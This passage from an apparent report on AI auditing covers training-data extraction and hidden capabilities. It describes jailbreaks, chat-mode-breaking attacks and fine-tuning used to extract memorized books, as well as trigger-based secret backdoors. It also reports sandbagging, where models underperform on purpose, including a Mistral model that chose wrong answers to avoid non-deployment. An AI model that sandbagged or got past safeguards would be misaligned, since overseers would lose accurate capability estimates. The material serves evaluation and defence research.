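An average of 96.4% per token gives about 16% for all 50. A passage is $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent queries have a chance of at least $p$ of producing the suffix at least once. Solving the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number of queries needed:

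$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the Pythia passage, 4 queries give a 50% chance and 14 give a 90% chance. An auditor can calculate $p_z$ from a single pass through the passage, but this requires the model's token probabilities, which chatbot services typically hide.

The two versions of the test can give very different totals. Greedy sampling from Pythia 2.8B extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages in its training data from the emails of the energy company Enron. With unlimited random samples, the figure levelled off at 9.04%. It can't rise further because the model samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage that needs any other token will never appear, however often the auditor repeats the prompt. Someone would have to change the prompt or the sampling settings to extract it.

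The greedy rate overstates how much a user would extract in only a few tries. When a passage counted as extracted only if the chance of success was at least even, random sampling needed more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate. The sampling method also changed which model leaked more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy sampling, but less under random sampling at every number of queries. The model reproduced emails it had never seen far less often, so these matches were not due to luck.

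Settings also affect audits of diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that fills in masked words over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models become more likely to reproduce training text verbatim as the number of steps increases. An auditor who uses few steps to save computing time will therefore report less memorization than one who uses more.

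### Longer prefixes

The length of the prefix also has a large effect. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested a six-billion-parameter open model on passages from its training data. The model completed 33% of them exactly when given a 50-token prefix and 65% when given 450 tokens. Each doubling of the prefix length added about ten percentage points.

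These percentages do not apply to the training data as a whole, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose many passages that were repeated in it. They estimated at least 1% for the whole dataset. But they tested the same model at both prefix lengths, so an auditor who used only short prefixes would have missed about half of what longer ones revealed.

Whether an auditor should use long prefixes depends on the threat model. An attacker who already holds most of a medical letter might use it to recover the last paragraph, but a stranger who knows only the patient's name has no such prefix. Carlini and colleagues point out that the need for long prefixes protects people from attackers but also hampers auditors. They knew of no way to find text that a model has memorized but rarely reveals, except by prompting it with long pieces of the training data, which auditors outside the company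 usually don't have.

### Attacks without the training data

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied extractable memorization, which is the training data an attacker can recover from a model without already having access to that data. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each model. They found between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorized 50-token sequences per model, whereas an earlier attack of this kind had confirmed only about 600 memorized passages in GPT-2.

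Most of that increase came from better checking of outputs, not better prompts. The earlier researchers had searched the web by hand to check whether an output was training text, while the 2023 study compared outputs with the training data automatically. The old attack had been working much better than anyone could verify. An audit can undercount even with a scoring rule as simple as an exact match if the auditors have no efficient way to apply it.

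Prompts did matter for ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same procedure recovered almost nothing from it, so it appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues suspected that its training as a chat assistant was hiding memorized text. They developed an attack that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and write like an ordinary text predictor. It then produced training data 150 times as often as under the earlier attacks. The team recovered more than 10,000 passages with $200 in queries and estimated that spending more would recover at least ten times as many.

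The attack worked on no other production model that the team tested, so it would have been of little use in a fixed battery.

### Whole books from production chatbots

Chatbots rarely continue a fragment of text when a user sends one, so the standard test tends to fail on them even if they have memorized the passage. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a two-phase procedure. They first gave a chatbot the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried up to 10,000 random variations of the instruction, a simple automated jailbreak. If it complied, they moved to the second phase and kept asking for more, without supplying further text from the book, until it refused or announced the end of the book, or the budget ran out.

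They ran the tests in August and September 2025. The table gives the best result for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

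The share counts only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words, so a chatbot that retells the plot in its own words scores zero. As a matched control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every model failed the first phase.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of how much each model memorized, because they tuned the settings separately for each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition considerably altered the share of the book they recovered. GPT-4.1's figure, the lowest in the table, also reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text, although this variant was also a stronger attack because it gave the model more of the book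 to work from. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, about 3,200 words, is a lower bound on what the model had memorized.

Results for most other books were much lower. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing more than 94% of four books, two of which were in copyright. One book failed the first phase on every model. The researchers had mostly picked books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily, so an average over these thirteen would probably overstate how much of a typical book the procedure recovers.

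### Suppressed or absent

When a chatbot does not reproduce a text, either its weights do not contain the text or its safety training prevents it from outputting the text. Prompts alone often cannot distinguish these explanations. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to distinguish them.

Researchers first gave GPT-4o plot summaries of short excerpts from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write each excerpt in the author's style. The model wrote passages that fitted the plots, but no stretch that matched the original text was longer than 26 words. An auditor could reasonably have concluded that the model passed.

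Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into the original text. In one experiment, they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by 32 other authors. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books they had not seen in fine-tuning, with single matching stretches of more than 460 words. The models could not have learned the wording of other authors' books from Murakami's novels, so it must already have been in their weights.

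To help test whether the fine-tuned models had just become good at guessing what an author would write, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on machine-written stories. These taught the same task with text that was unlikely to be in the models' original training data. The resulting models produced almost no long matches with *The Handmaid's Tale*, so learning the task was not enough. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on text like that in the original training data seems to make the model more likely to recall such text.

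The 85–90% figure needs some care, however, because it counts every word inside a match of at least five words, in any of 100 answers per excerpt. Many five-word phrases are common in English. In the experiments across authors, matches of five to nine words supplied 76.6% of the counted words, and matches of 50 words or more supplied 5.6%. By the same measure, unmodified GPT-4o covered 7.4% of the books on average. The evidence is much stronger for individual books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

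Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct comparison because Meta released its weights from before and after its training as an assistant. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, reproduced up to 92.0% of a test book by the five-word measure, with one match of 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant on Murakami, it reproduced between 49.7% and 80.3%. It also reproduced text from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

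The base model is a positive control because it shows that the text was in the weights before assistant training. If assistant training had erased the text, fine-tuning on another author could not have brought it back, so most of the drop in recall was suppression. Fine-tuning did not restore everything the base model could recall, and the rest could be either erased or still hidden.

An auditor of a closed model rarely gets the base version for comparison but may still be able to fine-tune the model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' paid services, without seeing the weights, and any customer who wanted the memorized text could do the same.

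Output filters can also hide memorized text. Gemini often returned an empty reply with the title of the book and a code meaning "recitation". An auditor who scored the empty reply as no reproduction would be right about what the user received, but the code is evidence that the model had begun to recite.

### Choosing which records to test

The auditor of a model trained on personal data also has to choose whose data to look for. Many privacy audits use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. This is easier than recovering the record, but it can still be harmful. For example, if everyone in the dataset has the same disease, confirming that a person's record is in it reveals that they have the disease.

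Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much privacy risk varies between training images. They used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. Their attack, LiRA, compares a model's score on an image with the scores of other models trained with and without it, to infer whether the image was used in training. They set the attack to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the images that were not used. It identified 4% of the training images across the whole dataset, but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the single most exposed image.

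The person behind that image gets no warning from an audit that reports only the 4%. Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an absurd "name and shame" defence, which publishes whether one particular person is in the dataset and reveals nothing about anyone else. An audit that averages over everyone gives this defence an excellent score, and the score improves as the dataset grows.

Training thousands of models to find the most exposed record takes too much computation for a routine audit. Aerni and colleagues instead plant several hundred canaries, artificial records designed to be as easy to detect as the most exposed real record. For an ordinary image classifier, pictures with random wrong labels work well because the model can only learn them by memorizing them. With 500 such canaries, 64 models were enough. The 500 most exposed real images worked less well. The attack identified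 only 63% of them, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

The canaries and the attack both have to suit the defence. Mislabelled images make poor canaries for systems that learn mostly from unlabelled images, because a wrong label does not make an image unusual to those systems. One defence scrambles the model's confidence scores but leaves its predicted labels unchanged, so an attack that uses confidence scores will fail where one that uses labels may succeed. Aerni and colleagues adapted both the attack and the canaries to each of five published defences. They found about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had, and the defences ranked in a completely different order.

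### A secret behind one prompt

Even with exposed records and a well-fitted attack, an audit will miss a secret that the model releases only in response to prompts the auditor never tries. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built models with such secrets by fine-tuning two open models, of about 1.4 and 1.5 billion parameters, on documents in which a reserved trigger phrase came before a secret. As in the standard test, the auditor would look for the secret by giving the model the text that precedes it in its own record.

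That test recovered nothing, and the model also passed the kind of check used after unlearning to test whether a model has "forgotten" a secret. But the trigger recovered the secret word for word in at least 98% of attempts.

Membership tests did better, depending on the length of the secret. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of five common tests detected 8% to 23% while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. For secrets of 16 tokens, it detected 94% to 98%. LiRA, a stronger test that requires the auditor to train comparison models, detected all of the secrets at every length, which shows that fine-tuning had left traces of them.

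Che and colleagues then took an unmodified model and put a lookup in front of it that returns the secret when a user sends the trigger. For every other input, the system's response is identical to the original model's. LiRA did no better than guessing, while the trigger worked every time. Inspecting the weights would not help either, because the secret is in the serving software. An auditor who could read that software would find it at once.

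An adaptive adversary would struggle with this system as much as a fixed battery does, because every wrong prompt fails equally and reveals nothing about the right one. These constructions assume a dishonest developer or fine-tuning service that wants to pass the audit. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers, but they show that a model can pass a memorization audit even when some prompt would recover the text.

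### A limit on every extractor

Differential privacy can support that kind of claim, because it restricts the training procedure instead of testing prompts afterwards. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ by one record, and any set $E$ of possible resulting models,

$$P(M(S) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(S') \in E)$$

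The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less any single record can influence the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each training example on each update and adds random noise. Practical versions also allow the inequality to fail with a small probability $\delta$, which is left out here.

A limit on extraction follows in two steps. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret without the model, using everything else he knows and as many guesses as he may submit. If the training data did not contain the secret, the model cannot improve on that chance, whatever prompts he sends. Adding the record can multiply the probability of any event by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and "the attack succeeds" is one such event. His chance of success is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. Applying the same inequality to the event that the attack fails gives a second limit,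 and both hold:

$$P(\text{extraction}) \le \min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right)$$

The argument does not depend on how the attacker chooses prompts, so it covers a stored list of prompts, a year-long adaptive search, attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an attacker who has the model's weights. Che and colleagues proved that the limit cannot be lowered in general, since for a dense set of values of $\kappa$ some private procedure reaches it exactly.

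The table applies the formula to an attacker with one guess. For a record that occurs several times, it applies the privacy inequality once per copy.

| Secret | $\varepsilon$ | Copies in the training data | Highest possible chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random four-digit PIN | 4 | 1 | 0.55% |
| Random four-digit PIN | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| Random four-digit PIN | 4 | 3 | 99% |
| Random four-digit PIN | 10 | 1 | 99.995% |
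| One of ten equally likely names | 4 | 1 | 98% |

The limit gives useful protection only in the first row. It gives little if the secret is easy to guess or occurs several times, or if $\varepsilon$ is large. To keep the chance of extraction below a risk level $\tau$ of at most one half, Che and colleagues require the secret to have at least $\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$ bits of min-entropy, where $m$ is the number of guesses. Min-entropy measures how hard the likeliest value is to guess, and each extra bit halves that value's probability. With $\varepsilon = 4$, one guess and a risk of 10%, the threshold is 9.09 bits, which means the likeliest value has a probability of about 1 in 546.

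The same threshold applies to canaries. When Che and colleagues planted secrets, guessing without using the model recovered 32.1% of those below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who counted the correct guesses as leaks would have wrongly concluded that the model's guarantee had failed.

A limit near 100% does not mean that the model leaks. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each. After ordinary fine-tuning, attacks recovered at least half of the items with ten copies from two of the models. After DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 5$, no attack recovered any item, even at 50 copies.

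For an item with 50 copies, the proof gives no useful limit. The only evidence at that level is that the audit extracted none of the 80 items, which is compatible with an extraction rate of up to about 3.7%. Aerni and colleagues report a similar result for image classifiers. To keep accuracy high, they ran DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, yet it protected the most exposed records better than any of the five other defences. DP-SGD can therefore be worth using even when its proof gives no useful limit, but an auditor then has to test it like any other defence.

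### Prompts in court

Copyright courts have had to consider both whether users can obtain protected text from a model and whether the model itself contains a copy, and answering these two questions requires different prompts.

In June 2025, two federal courts in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both courts noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' works. A few months after the rulings, their procedure recovered almost all of two other in-copyright books from a Claude model. The rulings therefore reflect the extraction evidence the plaintiffs produced and do not establish that extraction was impossible. The *Bartz* court did not extend its ruling to pirated copies, and the parties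 had settled by March 2026.

A German court reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music-rights society. The court held that a model's outputs and the memorized text in its weights can both be infringing copies. The evidence came from simple prompts, so OpenAI could not attribute the copying to a sophisticated attack. The ruling was under appeal as of January 2026.

In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a copyright scholar, argue that the court might have decided otherwise if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. An elaborate extraction can provide that evidence as well as a simple one, because if fine-tuning on Murakami makes a model reproduce another author's novel,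 the novel was already in the weights.

Fair use also depends on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the effort needed to extract the text matters. Liu and colleagues compare chatbot safeguards with those on Google Books, which shows only snippets of scanned books. A US appeals court accepted that project as fair use in 2015, partly because Google's security was good. By analogy, a developer could cite its refusals and filters, and an author could respond with an attack that gets past them. Finding no copied text through direct requests would therefore help the developer only until someone produced such an attack.

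The cost of extraction would be part of that argument. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet required a jailbreak and cost about $120, far more than the book. Recovering three-quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44 and required no jailbreak.

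## Can an audit reveal a capability that a model hides?

Fine-tuning made chatbots recite novels that they had not recited when asked. A test can miss a model's skills in the same way. A chatbot that solves 30% of a set of hacking challenges may be a mediocre hacker, or it may be a good one that had too few tools, had too little time, or was trained to fail. The score alone doesn't show which, so an auditor who wants to know what a model can do has to vary the test.

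### Abilities that nobody drew out

A model that hides nothing may still score low because the tester's prompts, tools or settings did not bring out what it could do, a problem called under-elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, includes remedies such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

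When a model works as an agent, its performance depends heavily on its token budget. In AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tasks, AISI found that raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved performance by about 25%. An auditor who stopped every attempt at one million tokens would have recorded many of these successes as failures.

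In the cybersecurity tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens $T$ that the agent used per attempt:

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same amount, $b$, to the rate until it levels off. Going from one million tokens to ten million is about 3.3 doublings, and getting the same gain again would require going from ten million to 100 million. AISI concludes that accurate estimates of hacking ability probably need much larger budgets than evaluators usually assume. Capability scores, like attack success rates, are hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with them.

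A fixed prompt can also suit one model better than another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every model's answers the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly on a model gives little information about its ability. It also recommends that evaluators report the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), the company that ran the model, and whether its safeguards were on.

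Tuning prompts to a model can inflate its score. If a model's true accuracy is 50% and a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions, the best score will typically be about 61%, even if the prompts make no difference and the scores vary independently. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. On a test of 100 questions, that leaves about 25 for the final score, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The recommended split is only a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions may prefer to use a smaller share for tuning and a larger share for the final score.

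Auditors who rely on published research also face the problem that many studies test old models. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

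Most papers did not state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who state their test dates may be unusually careful, but the difference is a reason to treat the larger figure with caution. The gap stayed positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

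Few papers described the settings of the models they tested. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Yet about half of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general.

Small handicaps can combine into a large loss of performance. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance and act independently, the model keeps $0.9^9$, or 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, which reduce it to 9.9%. That figure is an illustration rather than an experimental result. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that test, and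 those three also switch to an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies they audited, so a paper that tested an old model may still have reached the right conclusion. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no evidence of this.

### Password-locked models

A model sandbags when it hides an ability by underperforming on an evaluation. A developer might train a model to do this to avoid regulation, or a model might do it for its own reasons. In either case, better prompts and bigger budgets may not reveal the ability. To find out which methods do, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure.

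In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that hide a capability. They fine-tuned a capable model on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The resulting model performs well with the password and imitates the weaker model without it.

Anyone with the password can measure the hidden ability. A tester who lacks the password then tries to bring the ability out, and the researchers compare her result with the known answer. If $A$ is the model's accuracy in each condition,

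$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{elicited}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance. Password-locked models are therefore positive controls for elicitation, as deliberately unsafe models are for a jailbreak campaign.

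Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about seven billion parameters on coding, mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned them on correct answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a page of code.

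Training on one locked subject could also unlock others. A model locked on both coding and mathematics recovered both after training on only one, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject where the model was not underperforming did little to unlock the others.

If nobody can write a good demonstration but a tester can recognise a correct answer, the tester can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time having the model attempt 640 problems and then training it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics. If a locked model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts has a 94% chance of producing no correct answer to reward.

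The models may have been easy to unlock because the lock was added late, after they had already learned the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding something, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether a model is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports a contest that tested whether people could find out. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

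A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. Benign models had to stay within five points of the original model's score. The red team could also give any model a harmless quirk as a decoy.

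A blue team, also of three or four people, received the models' weights and test results and had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew was benign, but not the five models with one another. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and another 80 for a second phase, in which it could. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every benign model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. The table gives the blue team's estimates.

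| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

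The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team's estimates were more extreme than its beliefs because the rules rewarded confidence.

Most of the first-phase errors came from prompting. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Benign models also improved, but each responded to different prompts, so comparison with the reference model was a poor way to judge what was normal. Cedar improved less than the reference model. An eight-point gain on the hacking challenges correctly pointed to Oak, but by then the team had found similar signs almost everywhere.

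Reading the transcripts did not help much either. Cedar had learned to match the word probabilities of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. An automated reader found Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science questions suspicious because it was so close to half. The blue team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they had expected a model of that size to be more capable, but Yew was the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing.

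In a 40-hour trial game against simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts and accused no benign model. That sandbagger was trained on examples from a model told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The task was much harder in the final game, where the sandbaggers were trained to fail naturally and the other models were given misleading habits.

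Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, did better. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish a model told to pretend to be honest from one told to pretend to be dishonest. The probes indicated deception in Cedar across many tests. But double negatives and repeated answer options also set them off in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended. Maple looked suspicious because the blue team had calibrated its probes on a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect vanished when the researchers later used a larger set. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their correct result for Cedar.

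### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written for a task from the test. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password, and the team correctly identified it. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

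One demonstration of the same task thus restored full performance in every sandbagger. Demonstrations of other tasks were less reliable. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points on tic-tac-toe, but training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking. This fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found. Cedar was underperforming on nearly everything, so almost any demonstration would be of a task it was underperforming on, whereas Oak was underperforming on only one task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored performance in sandbagging models in earlier research, did not raise any model's scores in the game.

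A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging can train every model on a demonstration and use the higher score, whatever caused the increase. An auditor who wants to detect sandbagging has to know the cause, and the blue team often couldn't tell, because training also improved some benign models. One of these, Baobab, gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to accuse it. On tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so nearly any model could reach a perfect score by replaying the moves in the demonstration.

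The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, a recovered share of 2.7. Training evidently taught Oak something or improved how it approached the task, as well as unlocking the capability it had hidden.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, and that researchers keep working on detection. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on few cases. Two successes in two attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%, and both sandbagging models in the final game were versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

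### Adding noise

Testing a model by adding random noise to its weights requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise should make an ordinary model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the deliberate underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill.

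They tested each model at 100 levels of noise, with five random draws, and divided the best accuracy $m$ by the accuracy without noise, $b$:

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

The ratio can't fall below 1, because the unaltered model is among the candidates. Picking the best of hundreds of scores also raises the ratio slightly by chance. For ordinary models it never exceeded 1.14. For sandbagging models it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models had instructions to fail, but two were password-locked, with ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

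One experiment came closer to testing a model that underperforms on its own initiative. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, then let it find a note saying that its developer would not deploy it if it did too well. The model solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and did not mention the note in their reasoning. However, the unaltered model had written in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to stay below the threshold, so an auditor who read that reasoning would have caught it without any noise.

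The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models they had simply told to fail. Noise sometimes raised Cedar's score even after they had unlocked it with the password. A sandbagger that closely imitates a weaker model may not have a fragile mechanism for noise to break, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

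### Switching off attention heads

A more selective approach is to find the parts of the model involved in underperforming and disable only those. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues did this with attention heads, which carry information from one word to another and number in the thousands in a large model.

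Niyigaba and colleagues gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded each head's output and measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together across the questions. They kept the strongest quarter of the pairs as links and sorted the heads into groups that were densely linked when the model was answering honestly. For each of the $M$ heads they then calculated

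$$k_i = \frac{\text{links from head } i \text{ to its own group}}{M-1}$$

The average of $k_i$ fell when the model was sandbagging, for all four models and all four methods of forming the groups. The drops were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instructions changed the average by at most 0.24 points, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the drops.

They then switched off the heads whose links to their own group had fallen most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, including random heads from the same layers and heads with a similar number of links. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

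The benefit varied widely between models. Given an incentive to fail, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 20.0%, and also switching off the selected heads raised it to 47.1%. With the same combination, Mistral 24B's score fell from 24% to 19.4%.

Their strongest method uses correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to the selected heads. The table compares its accuracy after elicitation with that of other methods on two password-locked versions of Mistral, one based on the raw model and one on the version trained as an assistant.

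| Method | Locked raw model | Locked assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Training the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning recovered little here, though it had worked on every sandbagger in the auditing game. This may be partly because the benchmarks in the attention-head study are multiple-choice, the one format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. As the first row shows, giving these models five worked examples did as well as training their heads, so their locks, unlike Cedar's, were not very resistant to prompting. An auditor should try methods that take little effort before concluding that a model needs more demanding ones, and should not assume that fine-tuning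 always gives the highest score.

Noise can also raise a score without revealing any skill. When given an incentive to fail, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.5% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Noise injection raised its score to an average of 24.7%, about what it would get if the noise had merely made its answers random. The low starting score was better evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model has to know something about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

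To choose which heads to switch off, an auditor needs to record the model both answering honestly and underperforming. Niyigaba and colleagues could produce both behaviors with instructions, without the passwords of the locked models. It is unknown whether a model that underperforms for its own reasons would show the same pattern. They also do not claim to have shown that the change in links causes sandbagging.

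### When there is nothing to demonstrate

The most dependable method in these studies needs a correct example of the task, which nobody can write for an ability that exceeds anything people can do. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well short of their hidden ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

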